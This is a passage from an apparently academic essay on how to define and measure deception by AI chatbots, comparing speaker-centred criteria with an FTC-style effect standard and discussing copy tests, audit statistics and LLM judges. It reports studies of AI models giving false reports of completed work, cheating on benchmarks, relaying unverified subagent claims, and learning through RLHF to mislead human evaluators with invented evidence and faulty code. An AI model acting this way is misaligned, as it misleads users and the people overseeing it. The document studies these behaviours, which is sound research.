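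A false message between programs can also reach a person later. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Under the effect standard, the subagent's false message becomes deceptive when the main agent repeats it to someone likely to rely on it. Similarly, if a model cheats on a benchmark and its developer advertises the score, the advertisement can mislead customers even though the cheating misled only a program.

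The effect standard excludes deceptive plans that never leave a model's private reasoning, because they reach no listener. In the sales experiment by El and Zou, the models wrote out their reasoning before each pitch, and the customers saw only the pitch. Suppose a model planned to exaggerate a camera's battery life but then gave the correct figure. Researchers who score the reasoning might flag the plan, even though the customer received no false claim. Others already would not, because most philosophical definitions require more than a plan, and the monitor used by Asad and colleagues does not flag deceptive plans that the model rejects. If the exaggeration had reached the pitch, the plan would have been useful evidence that the claim was material.

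### Disputed outputs

When a user asks for fiction, the two rules can differ on what counts as a statement. In the party game that DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues ran in 2025, the models' false answers about their teams were lies if taken literally, since the researchers had told each model its team. But people who choose to play a bluffing game expect bluffs, so a false answer would not be deceptive under the effect standard as long as everyone understood it as a move in the game. The same applies to a short story or a villain's speech.

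The effect standard handles role-play better than a simple comparison with the model's beliefs does, but it excuses false statements only while the user keeps track of the fiction. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a doctor in a hospital drama and, twenty messages later, asks the "doctor" how much paracetamol she can take for her headache. If a significant minority of users in her position would treat the reply as real advice, the role-play doesn't excuse a wrong dose. It also doesn't excuse misleading readers who never agreed to the fiction, such as people who see a fictional product review on a shopping website.

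Both rules are hard to apply to claims of feeling. Suppose a companion chatbot tells a subscriber, "I missed you today." If the chatbot denies having feelings when asked neutral questions, the remark contradicts its elicited belief. But the developer may have trained it to deny them, so the contradiction reveals very little about what it believes or whether it feels anything.

Under the effect standard, the first issue is what subscribers take the remark to mean. Some will treat it as a pleasant convention, like a greeting card's "thinking of you". Others may believe something in the machine actually missed them, and renew their subscription because of it. A regulator could ask whether the company had a reasonable basis for the claim those subscribers understood it to be making, without settling whether machines can feel. Any company would currently find it hard to show such a basis. A notice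 that the chatbot is artificial, such as the one California's SB 243 can require, wouldn't resolve this, because a subscriber may know she is talking to a machine and still believe it missed her.

If a model's answer contradicts its belief, a warning makes little difference under the speaker-centred criterion, though one could argue that a speaker who tells people to check doesn't intend them to be sure. Under the effect standard, the warning's wording matters a lot. "I'm not sure about this figure, so check the packet before you take any" is much more likely to prevent belief in a false dose than a general notice like the one DeepSeek promised Italian users in December 2025. The label should therefore depend on what users believe after reading the whole reply, and finding that out requires evidence from users.

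### An invented audit

The following numbers are invented to illustrate how far the two rules could diverge. An auditor applies both rules to 1,000 outputs from one chatbot, with reliable evidence about the model's beliefs and how users would understand each output.

| | Meets the effect standard | Does not meet it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Meets the speaker-centred criterion | 8 | 4 | 12 |
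| Does not meet it | 62 | 926 | 988 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

The chatbot's deception rate is 1.2% under the speaker-centred criterion and 7.0% under the effect standard. Of the 74 outputs that meet at least one of these tests, only eight, or about 11%, meet both. The 62 that meet only the effect standard might be hallucinated doses and unfounded reports of finished work. The four that meet only the speaker-centred criterion might be lies that nobody would believe or that concern trivial matters.

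An auditor could make the rules look much closer by reporting that they agree on 93.4% of outputs. Nearly all of that agreement comes from the 926 outputs that neither rule flags. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would occur by chance if each rule flagged outputs at the same rate but independently of the other:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.934 - 0.9197}{1 - 0.9197} \approx 0.18$$

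A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The rules' verdicts therefore agree only slightly more than those of unrelated rules would.

Suppose a second invented chatbot has 30 outputs that meet the speaker-centred criterion and 40 that meet the effect standard. It has more deceptive outputs than the first under the speaker-centred criterion but fewer under the effect standard. Each developer could truthfully advertise the lower deception rate by choosing the standard that favours its product.

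Real results can also reverse depending only on how researchers treat omissions. Among the incomplete reviews in the study by Smyth and colleagues, Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed complete coverage in 9.8%, compared with 59.0% for Claude Opus 5. If silent gaps also count, Grok-4.6 rises to 75.6%, while Opus 5 stays at 59.0% because it mentioned the gap whenever it did not falsely claim complete coverage. Neither measure depends on what the models believed.

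Test conditions also affect the measured rate of deception. In the long workplace tasks in *DecepEval*, Grok 4.5 was deceptive in 3.1% of neutral versions and Claude Opus 5 in 58.3%. With an inducement, the rates rose to 99.6% and 83.3%. A single reported rate therefore depends on the developer's choice of test conditions as well as its definition of deception, and readers need to know both.

They also need to know what the rate is a percentage of. Across all 1,140 of Smyth and colleagues' runs, the rate is 35.9% if only explicit false claims count and 54.6% if omissions count too. Among only the incomplete runs, the corresponding rates are 52.8% and 80.4%.

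A developer that uses only one rule may also misjudge its progress. If the company in the invented audit eliminated all 12 outputs that meet the speaker-centred rule, its speaker-centred rate would fall to zero, but users would still receive 62 misleading answers per thousand. If it instead prevented 30 hallucinations by giving the model better medical sources, users would be noticeably better off, but the speaker-centred rate would not change. The company could avoid this mistake by publishing both rates and the number of outputs that meet both rules.

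Customers who see "deception rate: 1.2%" in an advertisement will probably assume that the chatbot misleads people in about 12 of every thousand answers. In the invented audit, it misleads them in 70 of every thousand. If the company left out its definition of deception, the advertised rate might itself be deceptive under Section 5.

### What a regulator would list

A regulator could not necessarily act on all 70 outputs that meet the effect standard. Section 5 covers practices "in or affecting commerce", and the FTC limited its 2016 policy on disguised advertising to commercial speech within its authority. A retailer's use of an assistant that misdescribes a car seat is clearly a commercial practice, but it is less clear that a free chatbot's mistaken answer about a medieval king is commercial speech, even if a student relies on it for an essay.

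The regulator also needs a company to hold responsible. If a hobbyist downloads an open model, changes it and runs it at home, its false answers may mislead the hobbyist, but the original developer may not have been involved in the change. A researcher studying the model's behaviour would keep those outputs in the sample. The regulator and the researcher might both keep the coding agent's false reports, because business customers count too, such as those Corpay misled about fuel discounts.

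State law would produce yet another list. Every state has a statute resembling the FTC Act, but Gillis and colleagues report that 21 states exempt insurance companies, 14 exempt utilities and seven exempt most lenders and creditors. An insurer's chatbot could therefore give the same false answer in two states and violate the consumer statute in only one, though a researcher would have no reason to score the two answers differently.

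Hallucinations would be contested under any of these laws. The FTC's proposed statement would not treat them as a violation by themselves, so many of the 62 outputs that only the effect standard flags could lose the deceptive label. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* points out that hallucinations would be difficult to separate from deliberate steering, because AI systems already give different answers to the same question and the agency has no test for doing so. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has been stricter. It warned in 2023 that a bank's chatbot might break the law by giving a wrong answer where the law requires accurate information, according to *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy*, a July 2026 article in Consumer Finance Monitor.

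Finally, a regulator would count practices and companies, while a researcher counts outputs. If 20 of the 70 misleading answers came from one retailer's faulty table of crash-test results, a researcher would count all 20, and the FTC would probably treat them as one case. The agency might also pursue claims that no audit of outputs would find, such as an advertisement promising that the assistant had checked every seat.

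## Measuring whether an output is likely to mislead

Anyone counting misleading answers, whether for a regulator or a benchmark, needs evidence of how people interpret them. Advertising lawyers often get such evidence from a copy test, a controlled survey that shows people a message and measures how they interpret it. The method works quite well for a single chatbot answer but is much harder to apply to millions of different answers.

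### A copy test for one answer

Suppose a parent asks a retailer's chatbot whether a car seat is safe, and it replies, "It did very well in the frontal crash test." The seat failed its side-impact test. The reply is true, so the case depends on whether parents infer that the seat passed all its crash tests.

A researcher first has to recruit the right audience, in this case parents who expect to buy a car seat soon. When the FTC challenged advertisements for "free" tax filing with TurboTax, its staff used a survey of taxpayers who did not qualify for the free version, because they were the people who would lose money if they misunderstood the ads. According to the FTC's *Opposition to Intuit Inc.'s Motion in Limine to Exclude Testimony* (2023), a "substantial portion" of them wrongly thought they could file for free. The Fifth Circuit (2026) later vacated the FTC's order against Intuit, which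 makes TurboTax, for a reason unrelated to the quality of the survey: the agency had tried the case before its own administrative judge.

The researcher then divides 400 parents at random into two groups. One group reads the chatbot's reply. The other reads a control version, in which a sentence about fitting the seat in a car replaces the one about the crash test. Some people in the control group will still say the seat passed all its tests, because they guess, read carelessly or assume that shops sell only seats that have passed.

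Both groups answer open questions first, such as "What does this reply tell you about the seat?" These don't suggest an answer, but people may leave out something they took for granted. Closed questions, such as "Does the reply say or suggest that the seat passed all its crash tests?", catch more of these inferences but can also suggest them to people who hadn't made them. The results also depend a good deal on the wording. Preston and Richards report that in the survey about the "Cashmora" sweater, 12% of people mentioned cashmere when asked what they thought of the sweater, 15% when asked whether they would buy it, and 22% when asked what it was made of.

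Suppose 62 of the 200 parents who read the real reply take away the false claim, compared with 18 of the 200 in the control group. These numbers are invented. The net misled rate is the difference between the two shares:

$$d = \frac{62}{200} - \frac{18}{200} = 0.31 - 0.09 = 0.22$$

The standard error, which measures how much this difference would vary from one survey to another by chance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.31 \times 0.69}{200} + \frac{0.09 \times 0.91}{200}} \approx 0.038$$

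The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 14.5 to 29.5 percentage points, so the crash-test sentence probably misleads between about 15% and 30% of parents.

The choice of control changes what this number means. A control without the crash-test sentence suits an accusation about what the reply implied. If many parents already assume that every seat on sale has passed its tests, this control group will share that belief, and the subtraction will remove it from the result. This is fair if the seller did nothing to encourage the belief. For an accusation about what the reply omitted, the researcher could instead use a control that reveals the failed side-impact test, which would measure how much the seller gained by leaving it out.

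In the FTC's case against Telebrands, which sold an abdominal belt called the Ab Force, the two sides argued over the control advertisement in the FTC staff's copy test. Staff of the FTC (2004) conceded that the control was flawed, but argued that the administrative judge could still use it to calculate the net rate. They also argued that a test should not have to control for consumers' existing beliefs if the seller intends to exploit them. The commissioners read the advertisements themselves and concluded that the ads "clearly convey" the alleged claims. The FTC reported that the copy test and expert testimony confirmed this reading.

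### How many misled readers are enough

The FTC has never set a minimum percentage of consumers who must be misled, but Preston and Richards collected the figures from its cases up to 1986. The lowest valid figure they found was 9%, from a 1952 case about an aspirin-based remedy that the seller advertised for arthritis. The FTC wrote that this figure alone was sufficient. People sometimes cite a 5% figure from *A.A. Friedman* (1968), but those surveyed had not seen the advertisement, and the FTC thought the advertisement could deceive many more than 5%.

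The agency has also rejected some percentages as too small. In the Firestone case, only 1.4% of people thought the advertising made one of the alleged claims. In other cases, between 2% and 4% thought an antiperspirant advertisement promised no visible residue, and one person in 13,000 thought a fruit drink was advertised as equivalent to orange juice.

Later cases usually involved larger shares. Between 17% and 25% of people thought advertisements for the painkiller Anacin claimed that it relieved tension, and 42% misunderstood Ford's claims about fuel economy. In their 1984 analysis for Congress, Commissioners Bailey and Pertschuk suggested that 20% or 25% would generally be enough, and that a smaller share might do if people could suffer physical injury or lose a lot of money.

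A net rate of 22 points would probably satisfy this test, particularly for a product that protects children. Even the lower end of the interval is above the 9% in the arthritis case and slightly above the 14% in *Benrus Watch*. This comparison probably understates how strong the evidence is, because the older percentages seem to be raw shares, with nothing subtracted for a control group, and the raw share in the car-seat survey is 31%.

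The advertising industry once proposed a much higher threshold. Its trade association paid for a study in which Jacob Jacoby and colleagues showed 2,700 people in shopping malls two television clips each. The viewers marked six statements about each clip as true or false and got 30% of them wrong. The industry argued that if people misunderstand about 30% of everything they see on television, a company should not be liable for misunderstandings below that level.

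Preston and Richards answer that Jacoby's study measured miscomprehension rather than deception. A viewer miscomprehends an advertisement by taking it to say something it doesn't, and is deceived if what they take it to say doesn't match the product. If an advertisement correctly calls a product blue and a viewer thinks it said green, both occur. If it calls a blue product green and the viewer understands it perfectly, only deception occurs.

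A control group also addresses the industry's legitimate worry about careless readers. The 18 control parents who reported the false claim provide an estimate of errors from careless reading for this reply and this question. A general figure of 30% can't provide that, especially since people guessing at true-or-false statements would get half of them wrong.

### Belief and choice

For advertisements, the FTC usually assumes that people who understand a false claim may also believe it. The difference between understanding and belief matters more with chatbots. If a chatbot says that an adult can take 6 grams of paracetamol a day, nearly everyone will understand the claim, but a conventional copy test would measure only that understanding, not how many people believe the claim. The researcher should therefore also ask people how much they think an adult can safely take, and compare their answers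 with those of a control group that saw no dose.

To test materiality, the researcher can correct the false belief and see whether people choose differently. Suppose the researcher picks 31 of the 62 misled parents at random and tells them about the failed side-impact test. All 62 then choose between this seat and a similar one that passed every test but costs $20 more. If 24 of the 31 uncorrected parents choose the cheaper seat, compared with 11 of the 31 corrected ones, the correction reduced the cheaper seat's share by about 42 percentage points. The 95% interval is wide because the sample is small, but it runs from roughly 20 to 64 points and so excludes zero.

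This avoids the problem with Kraft's survey, in which people were asked only whether they would stop buying the cheese. The method is imperfect because any warning about a crash test makes parents think harder about safety. To account for this, a second comparison group could receive an equally prominent correction about something less important, such as the weight of the seat.

### Many messages, each with one reader

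A copy test measures the effect of a whole advertising campaign reasonably well because the advertiser shows many people the same message, whereas a chatbot company delivers millions of messages, most of which only one person will read.

Suppose 2% of a chatbot's answers contain a false claim that matters, each false answer misleads 22% of the people who might read it, and true answers mislead nobody. If each conversation contains one answer, the share of conversations that mislead someone is

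$$0.02 \times 0.22 = 0.0044, \text{ or } 0.44\%$$

In ten million conversations, the chatbot would mislead about 44,000 people. If the FTC judged each answer separately, every false one would be deceptive, because it would mislead 22% of its potential readers, a significant minority. If the FTC judged the chatbot as a single practice and counted the people misled as a share of all its users, the rate would be 0.44%, well below the 1.4% that was too low in the Firestone case.

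The law ignores very small percentages to protect sellers from odd misreadings by people who would misunderstand almost anything, and this reason gives some support to the first calculation. The 44,000 people did not misread anything. Each received a false answer and took it as a fair number of others would have. They are a small share of users only because most users asked something else or got a correct answer.

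But if every false answer counted as a separate violation, any company offering a general-purpose chatbot would break the law constantly. An order against one answer would also achieve little, since the chatbot may never write exactly that answer again. It seems better to use individual answers to decide whether people are misled, and then look at the practice behind them, such as giving drug doses without consulting a reliable source, to decide whether to hold the company responsible and what it should change. A regulator could then consider how often the practice produces false answers, what share of readers they mislead and how badly those readers could be hurt.

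The error rate still depends on how broadly the answers are grouped. A chatbot that is wrong 2% of the time overall might be wrong in 10% of its answers about doses. The company would prefer to use the overall rate and a regulator the rate for the narrower group, so they should agree on the groups before they see the results.

Like chatbots, salespeople speak to one customer at a time and don't always use the same words, but the FTC has still treated it as deceptive when a representative misstates the purpose of a visit. Sales staff often share a script or training, which helps show that their statements belong to one practice. A chatbot has no script, but its company can store and sample its conversations much more easily than it could record visits to people's homes.

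Sampling these conversations is expensive, partly because false answers are rare. At a 2% error rate, researchers must check about 10,000 answers to find 200 false ones. Suppose they then show each of the 200 to 20 readers. The resulting 4,000 readings contain less information than 4,000 unrelated ones, because some answers are more convincing than others. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect:

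$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)r$$

Here $m$ is the number of readers per answer, and $r$ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between answers. If $r$ is 0.2, the design effect is 4.8, and the 4,000 readings give about as much information as 830 independent ones. Showing 1,000 false answers to four readers each would raise that to 2,500, but the researchers would have to check about 50,000 answers to find that many false ones.

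The readers in such a study also didn't ask the question themselves, and they may not be ill, lonely or in a hurry like the actual user. Researchers can reduce this problem by showing them the whole conversation and recruiting people in similar circumstances. A company could instead test real users by adding corrections to a random selection of false answers and comparing what people do next, but it would knowingly leave the other users with false information, such as a wrong dose of medicine.

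### From human readers to simulated ones

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have mostly looked for substitutes. But one of the clearest early experiments did use people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) teaches models to give better answers or merely more convincing ones. RLHF trains a model by rewarding it for replies people are likely to approve.

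The researchers gave 35 experienced readers a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's choice with its argument. The readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Ten programming students, who could run their own tests, had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. For each task, the researchers used 250 questions and compared the same model before and after RLHF.

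After training, the share of the models' work that people approved rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, but the work was barely more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that readers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The share of faulty programs that people accepted rose by 18.3 points. The trained models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tended to run.

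These figures are close to a net misled rate, with the untrained model as the control. Nobody had told the models to deceive, and the researchers did not need to establish what the models believed. They also tested a detector that examines a model's internal activity. It had scored 99.3%, where chance is 50%, at identifying a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on the misleading answers from ordinary RLHF.

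The models were small and are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots. The readers also differed from ordinary users. They knew that the answers might be wrong and earned more for correct decisions, but the time limit made careful checking difficult.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, cite this experiment as evidence that training with human feedback doesn't remove deceptive behaviour. They criticise existing measures for being based on the form of a statement instead of its effect on the listener. Their alternative uses language models in place of human listeners. One model plays, for instance, someone selling a house, another plays the buyer, and a third estimates what the buyer believes after each reply.

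Their measure, belief misalignment, is the distance between the listener's beliefs and the truth. In simplified form:

$$\text{misalignment} = \sum_i |b_i - f_i|$$

Here $b_i$ is the probability the buyer assigns to a feature of the house, such as a garage, and $f_i$ is 1 if the house has it and 0 if not. Suppose there is no garage, and the seller's remarks raise the buyer's belief that there is one from 0.5 to 0.9. Misalignment on that feature also rises from 0.5 to 0.9. An earlier measure recorded only the size of the change in belief, 0.4, so it would have given the same score if there had been a garage and the seller had told the truth.

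In these dialogues, models with apparently harmless goals were deceptive in about 26% of their turns, and models trained with RLHF averaged 43%. After further training to reduce belief misalignment, deception was 77.6% lower than in other models trained to follow instructions. The measure also agreed with people's judgements of deceptiveness more closely than the four existing measures the researchers tested. That is encouraging, but recognising a reply as deceptive is different from believing it.

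Belief misalignment is similar to an effect standard but differs in two important ways. First, a buyer who starts with a false belief and learns nothing still counts as misaligned, even if the seller did nothing to create or support that belief. Researchers would need a control dialogue to separate these cases from ones where the seller misled the buyer. Second, the simulated buyer is naive by design. The researchers gave it no reason to suspect the seller, and their formal model assumes that it treats each stated fact as very likely to be true. A more sceptical buyer would probably have lower misalignment scores in the same dialogues.

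El and Zou instead used simulated customers to choose between sales pitches. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different biographies, who explained what they thought of two pitches for the same product and picked one. In one version of the training, the models learned only from the winning pitches, and in another they also learned to predict the customers' comments. The researchers tested both versions on 1,024 new products.

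"Moloch's Bargain" summarises the sales results as a 6.3% increase in sales accompanied by a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. These two figures come from different versions of the training. The Llama model trained only on winning pitches gained 6.3 percentage points against the untrained model, and its misrepresentations rose by 5.7%. The version that also learned from comments gained 5.9 points, and its misrepresentations rose by 14.0%, or about three more false pitches in every thousand.

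The Qwen model's results fit the idea of a trade-off even less well. When it was trained only on the winning pitches, its misrepresentations rose by 57% while its sales hardly changed. The study shows that training for sales can increase false claims, but not that the false claims produced the sales. Nobody asked the customers, real or simulated, what they believed about a product. An experiment closer to the legal test would have corrected the false claim in some pitches and counted how many customers changed their choice.

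### Scoring transcripts without a listener

The cheapest substitute is to have a language model judge the transcript, with no listener involved. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Microsoft built for this kind of audit. The auditor defines in writing the behaviour to be measured. Language models then draft test scenarios, play the user in conversations with the chatbot, and judge the transcripts.

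In their example, the researchers define deception as "material conversational misrepresentation". A misrepresentation occurs when the chatbot conveys something that conflicts with reference material, such as supplied documents or tool results, or claims more certainty or support than that material provides. It can do this by assertion, implication, selective omission or agreement with the user. The misrepresentation is material if correcting it would probably meaningfully change what the user understands about the task, relies on or decides.

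The researchers deliberately left intent out of the definition because, they say, nobody can identify it from a transcript alone. The definition also excludes fiction, role-play and minor errors. A clear and timely warning about uncertainty can prevent a violation, but a later correction doesn't erase one. Much of this resembles the FTC's test, including the rule that a claim needs a reasonable basis. But in ASSERT, a claim can be material even if correcting it would change only the user's understanding, while the FTC is concerned with what consumers choose or do.

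The researchers tested GPT-5.5 in 120 scenarios, five for each combination of six kinds of misrepresentation and four situations, such as a user who relies on the answer or states a false premise. Grok-4.3 played the user for up to six turns. GPT-5.5 also judged the transcripts, and found at least one violation in 18% of them. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke misrepresentation, so this is not an estimate of how often GPT-5.5 misleads people in ordinary use.

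The researchers then changed one part of the method at a time. When the same judge marked the same transcripts again, the compliance rate stayed between 81% and 83%. When GPT-5.5 also played the user, the rate rose above 90%. Different judges marking the original transcripts gave rates from 80% to 95%. Requiring clearer evidence before marking a violation raised the rate from about 80% under the loosest standard to over 90% under the strictest.

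Even judges with similar overall rates often flagged different transcripts. GPT-5.5 and Opus-4.7 differed by only two points overall, but they disagreed on 26 of the 120 transcripts and both flagged only ten. Opus-4.7 more often flagged transcripts where the chatbot gave way slightly under pressure, and GPT-5.5 more often flagged literal factual errors. They still disagreed on 20 transcripts when one overall judgement replaced the detailed scoring rules.

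The choice of judge also changed which chatbot looked best. The table gives the share of each chatbot's transcripts that each judge found compliant.

| Judge | GPT-5.5's transcripts | Opus-4.7's transcripts | Grok-4.3's transcripts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 50% |
| Opus-4.7 | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| Grok-4.3 | 95% | 99% | 97% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first when it is the judge and last when Grok-4.3 is. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that a difference between chatbots means little unless it is larger than the differences that reasonable changes in method produce. By that rule, no single judge's results could support an advertisement claiming that one of these chatbots deceives people less than another.

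A violation rate can also be high because ASSERT fails a transcript if the judge finds a violation of any one criterion. Suppose ten criteria apply and the judge wrongly reports a violation of each 2% of the time, independently of the others. Then $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18%, of faultless transcripts would fail, which matches the share that failed in the main test. Those failures weren't necessarily false alarms, but researchers would need to check the judge's verdicts against people's to rule that out.

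Xu and colleagues made such a check for DecepEval. Five volunteers rated each of 100 cases, and the model judge agreed with their combined verdict on 97. That is much better agreement than the judges in ASSERT had with one another, perhaps because DecepEval's tasks spell out the relevant facts. The sample may also have contained many easy cases. Most of the disagreements concerned information that an agent had quietly left out, which the judge flagged more readily than the volunteers did.

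DecepEval draws on both standards. Each workplace scenario specifies who receives the agent's report and which omissions might mislead their decisions. But Xu and colleagues also give the agent the true facts and treat it as aware of them. If a tool reports that a file doesn't exist and the agent claims to have downloaded it, that counts as deception. This is meant to exclude falsehoods that an agent repeats because it never had the correct information. An effect standard would include those if they were likely to mislead the manager who received the report. Some of the cases counted as deception may still be mistakes, since an agent can overlook facts it has.

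### Choosing a stand-in for the reasonable consumer

Of these substitutes, only human readers can acquire the false belief. They also vary, and an effect standard has to preserve that variation. Wen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.63 between different people's judgements of the same programs. This disagreement is noise to someone trying to establish whether a program works, but under the FTC's test it may show that a significant minority would believe a false claim that most people would reject. A model that predicts the typical reader's reaction could miss this minority, so researchers should ask it to estimate the share of readers who would be misled and then compare the estimate with a survey.

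A more basic problem with simulated users is that the model's training data may already contain the right answer. A language model with good medical training data won't readily accept that 6 grams of paracetamol is a safe daily dose, although many people would. Researchers can instruct it to act like someone who doesn't know the limit or who trusts chatbots, but then they are choosing how gullible the consumer is, which is part of what they set out to measure. El and Zou's human check showed that people also preferred the trained model's pitches, but not that the simulated customers believed the same things as real ones.

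Model judges are more like the FTC's commissioners than like consumers, since judges and commissioners read a message and decide what other people would take it to mean. In an earlier study that Preston and Richards cite, 87.2% of 3,337 FTC cases between 1916 and 1973 contained no tangible evidence beyond the advertisements themselves. As *Kraft* shows, courts accept a decision based on the advertisement alone when an implied claim is reasonably clear. Relying on the transcript alone is harder to justify for the 26 transcripts on which GPT-5.5 and Opus-4.7 disagreed, which would be good candidates for a copy test.

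A large audit could use a model to judge every transcript and people to measure the model's errors. The researchers would draw a random sample of both flagged and unflagged transcripts and use copy tests to find out which ones mislead a significant minority. From this they could estimate the judge's sensitivity, the share of misleading transcripts it flags, and its specificity, the share of the others it leaves alone. A standard formula then corrects the overall rate:

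$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose the judge flags 18% of transcripts, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The corrected rate is 0.08 divided by 0.70, or about 11%. If the specificity is 85% instead, the corrected rate falls to less than 5%. The researchers should therefore spend much of their survey budget on transcripts the judge did not flag, even though most of them will be harmless.

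## The case for an effect standard and the objections to it

Surveys and audits can estimate how many people an answer would mislead, but they can't settle whether "deceptive" is the right word for it. The case for using the word this way has four steps:

1. The label "deceptive" should track harm to people who rely on a model's outputs.
2. That harm comes from a false belief about something that matters to them, not from the speaker's state of mind.
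3. Nobody can yet establish reliably what a model believes or intends.
4. Researchers and regulators should therefore apply the label according to an output's likely effect.

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, makes nearly all of this argument. He writes that a system able to persuade consumers to buy a harmful product, or to persuade its operators to connect it to other computers, is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". He also expects philosophers to keep disputing for some time whether AI systems have beliefs and intentions.

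The argument for an effect standard depends mostly on whether a speaker's state of mind changes the harm. If it doesn't, the standard would be right even if researchers could read a model's intentions perfectly. If it does, our ignorance of it is only a temporary reason to leave it out of the standard. Tarsney thought researchers might agree within a few years on how to find out what a model "really believes", though he expected desires and intentions to be much harder.

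### What the label is for

Robot ethicists have had a similar dispute. Therapists give older people Paro, a furry robot seal, for comfort. Some ethicists see no deception in this, because Paro can comfort people without anyone intending them to think it is a real seal. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, focus instead on the person deceived, arguing that robots can create false beliefs without anyone intending it, and that this is wrong when it harms individuals or society, whether or not it benefits a deceiver. If a robot's manner leads a patient to overestimate what it can do for her, her family has reason to object, whatever the manufacturer intended.

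Safety researchers can answer that they use the label for a different purpose, to predict what a model will do next. Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, gives the example of a model that learned from internet forums the false claim that there is a seahorse emoji. The model represents the claim as true, repeats it to a user and convinces her with a link to a forum post. The statement is deceptive under Tarsney's definition, but a researcher who therefore looked for a hidden goal behind it would be wasting her time.

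If an answer is deceptive under an effect standard, the next user who gets it will probably be misled too. The standard also does more than compensate victims, since the FTC's usual remedy is an order to stop. But it is little help in predicting how the model will behave in a different setting.

A regulator can reasonably treat systems that mislead people in different ways alike, but a researcher trying to repair one needs to know how it misleads. In *AI Deception*, Park and colleagues distinguish systems that deceive to promote a goal from those that flatter users, imitate common mistakes or rationalise their own behaviour. They want strict regulatory scrutiny for systems capable of any of these. But they expect "lie detectors", which compare a model's output with its internal representation of the truth, to help only with some of them, such as strategic deception and flattery. A model that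 has learned a common mistake would pass such a test.

### Whether intent changes the harm

A parent who buys an unsafe car seat is in the same danger whether the assistant lied or made a mistake. One possible reply is that deception also does a separate wrong. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, a 2024 paper, argues that deception always carries a high "process harm" because it circumvents a person's ability to decide rationally. But a parent who hears an honest mistake also decides on the basis of false information. People usually resent a lie more than a mistake, and a parent who learned that the retailer had trained its assistant to give false assurances would have a grievance beyond the unsafe seat. But that grievance is against the retailer, and nobody has to study the model's mind to establish it.

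The better objection is that a deliberate deceiver will adapt and deceive again. Thormann makes this argument without assuming that machines have minds, by defining more modest versions of belief and desire. A system has them if its internal states work together to bring about one thing when another is the case, and if different combinations of states produce different behaviour. A thermostat just about qualifies, because it registers one temperature, aims at another and switches the heating to reach it. A system deceives strategically if it causes a listener to believe something the system represents as false, and does so because it aims to produce that belief and represents its behaviour as a way to produce it. A thermostat can't do this because it doesn't register what anyone believes.

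Thormann then compares a system that can deceive strategically with one that only makes misleading statements by reflex or by accident. The strategic system can adjust to what its listener believes, what evidence she has, and whether anyone is testing it, so it is more likely to succeed, and in more situations. Tarsney similarly concedes in a footnote that a system that intends to deceive may mislead people in a wider range of circumstances.

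Some simple arithmetic shows where intent comes in. The expected harm from a kind of false answer is

$$H = n \times q \times m \times h$$

where $n$ is the number of conversations, $q$ the share that contain the false answer, $m$ the share of those users who believe it, and $h$ the average loss to each. Suppose that two shopping assistants each give a false assurance in 1% of test conversations. The misinformed one does the same in real use, 20% of customers believe it, and each loses $50 on average. Over 100,000 conversations, the expected loss is $10,000. The selling assistant gives the false assurance in 3% of real conversations, because real customers can pay, and words it so well that 30% believe it. Its expected loss is $45,000.

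Intent isn't a term in this formula, so the claim that harm comes from the false belief still holds. But intent is evidence about the other terms, and it matters most when tests understate them. An auditor who could observe every real conversation would hardly need that evidence, but one who had only test results would badly underestimate the harm from the selling assistant unless she had some sign that its answers depended on the sale.

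An error can do more harm than a strategic lie, because a single mistake in a popular chatbot can reach millions of people, while a lie may depend on circumstances that rarely arise. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) suggests that manipulation nobody intended may be a much greater threat than people who use generative AI to manipulate others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly counts dependence on AI among unintended harms, but neither source measures how intended and unintended harms compare.

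The phrase "something that matters to them" raises a different difficulty, because errors too small to matter to one listener can add up. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, who study law and technology, use the term "careless speech" for plausible, confident answers that contain small inaccuracies, misleading references or bias. They worry about the cumulative damage to science, education and public knowledge. An invented middle name for a minor poet isn't material, but if people copy thousands of such errors into essays and web pages, everyone's sources get worse. Wachter and her colleagues want the law to give developers a duty to reduce careless speech. That seems better than broadening "deceptive" to cover each small error, but it means an effect standard with a materiality test can't be the only rule about false outputs.

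Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, are concerned with influence that companies build into default settings, automated suggestions and the ordinary flow of conversation. They also point out that users take some part in their own deception. An auditor who scores one answer at a time could easily miss this kind of deception, because no single answer has to contain a false claim.

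### Evidence about models' minds

Researchers have some evidence about what goes on inside models. They commonly give a model true and false statements, record its internal activity, and train a second program, called a probe, to tell from that activity which statements are true. Thormann notes that an accurate probe doesn't prove that the model has beliefs, because the activity may track something that merely accompanies truth in the training text, such as social acceptability.

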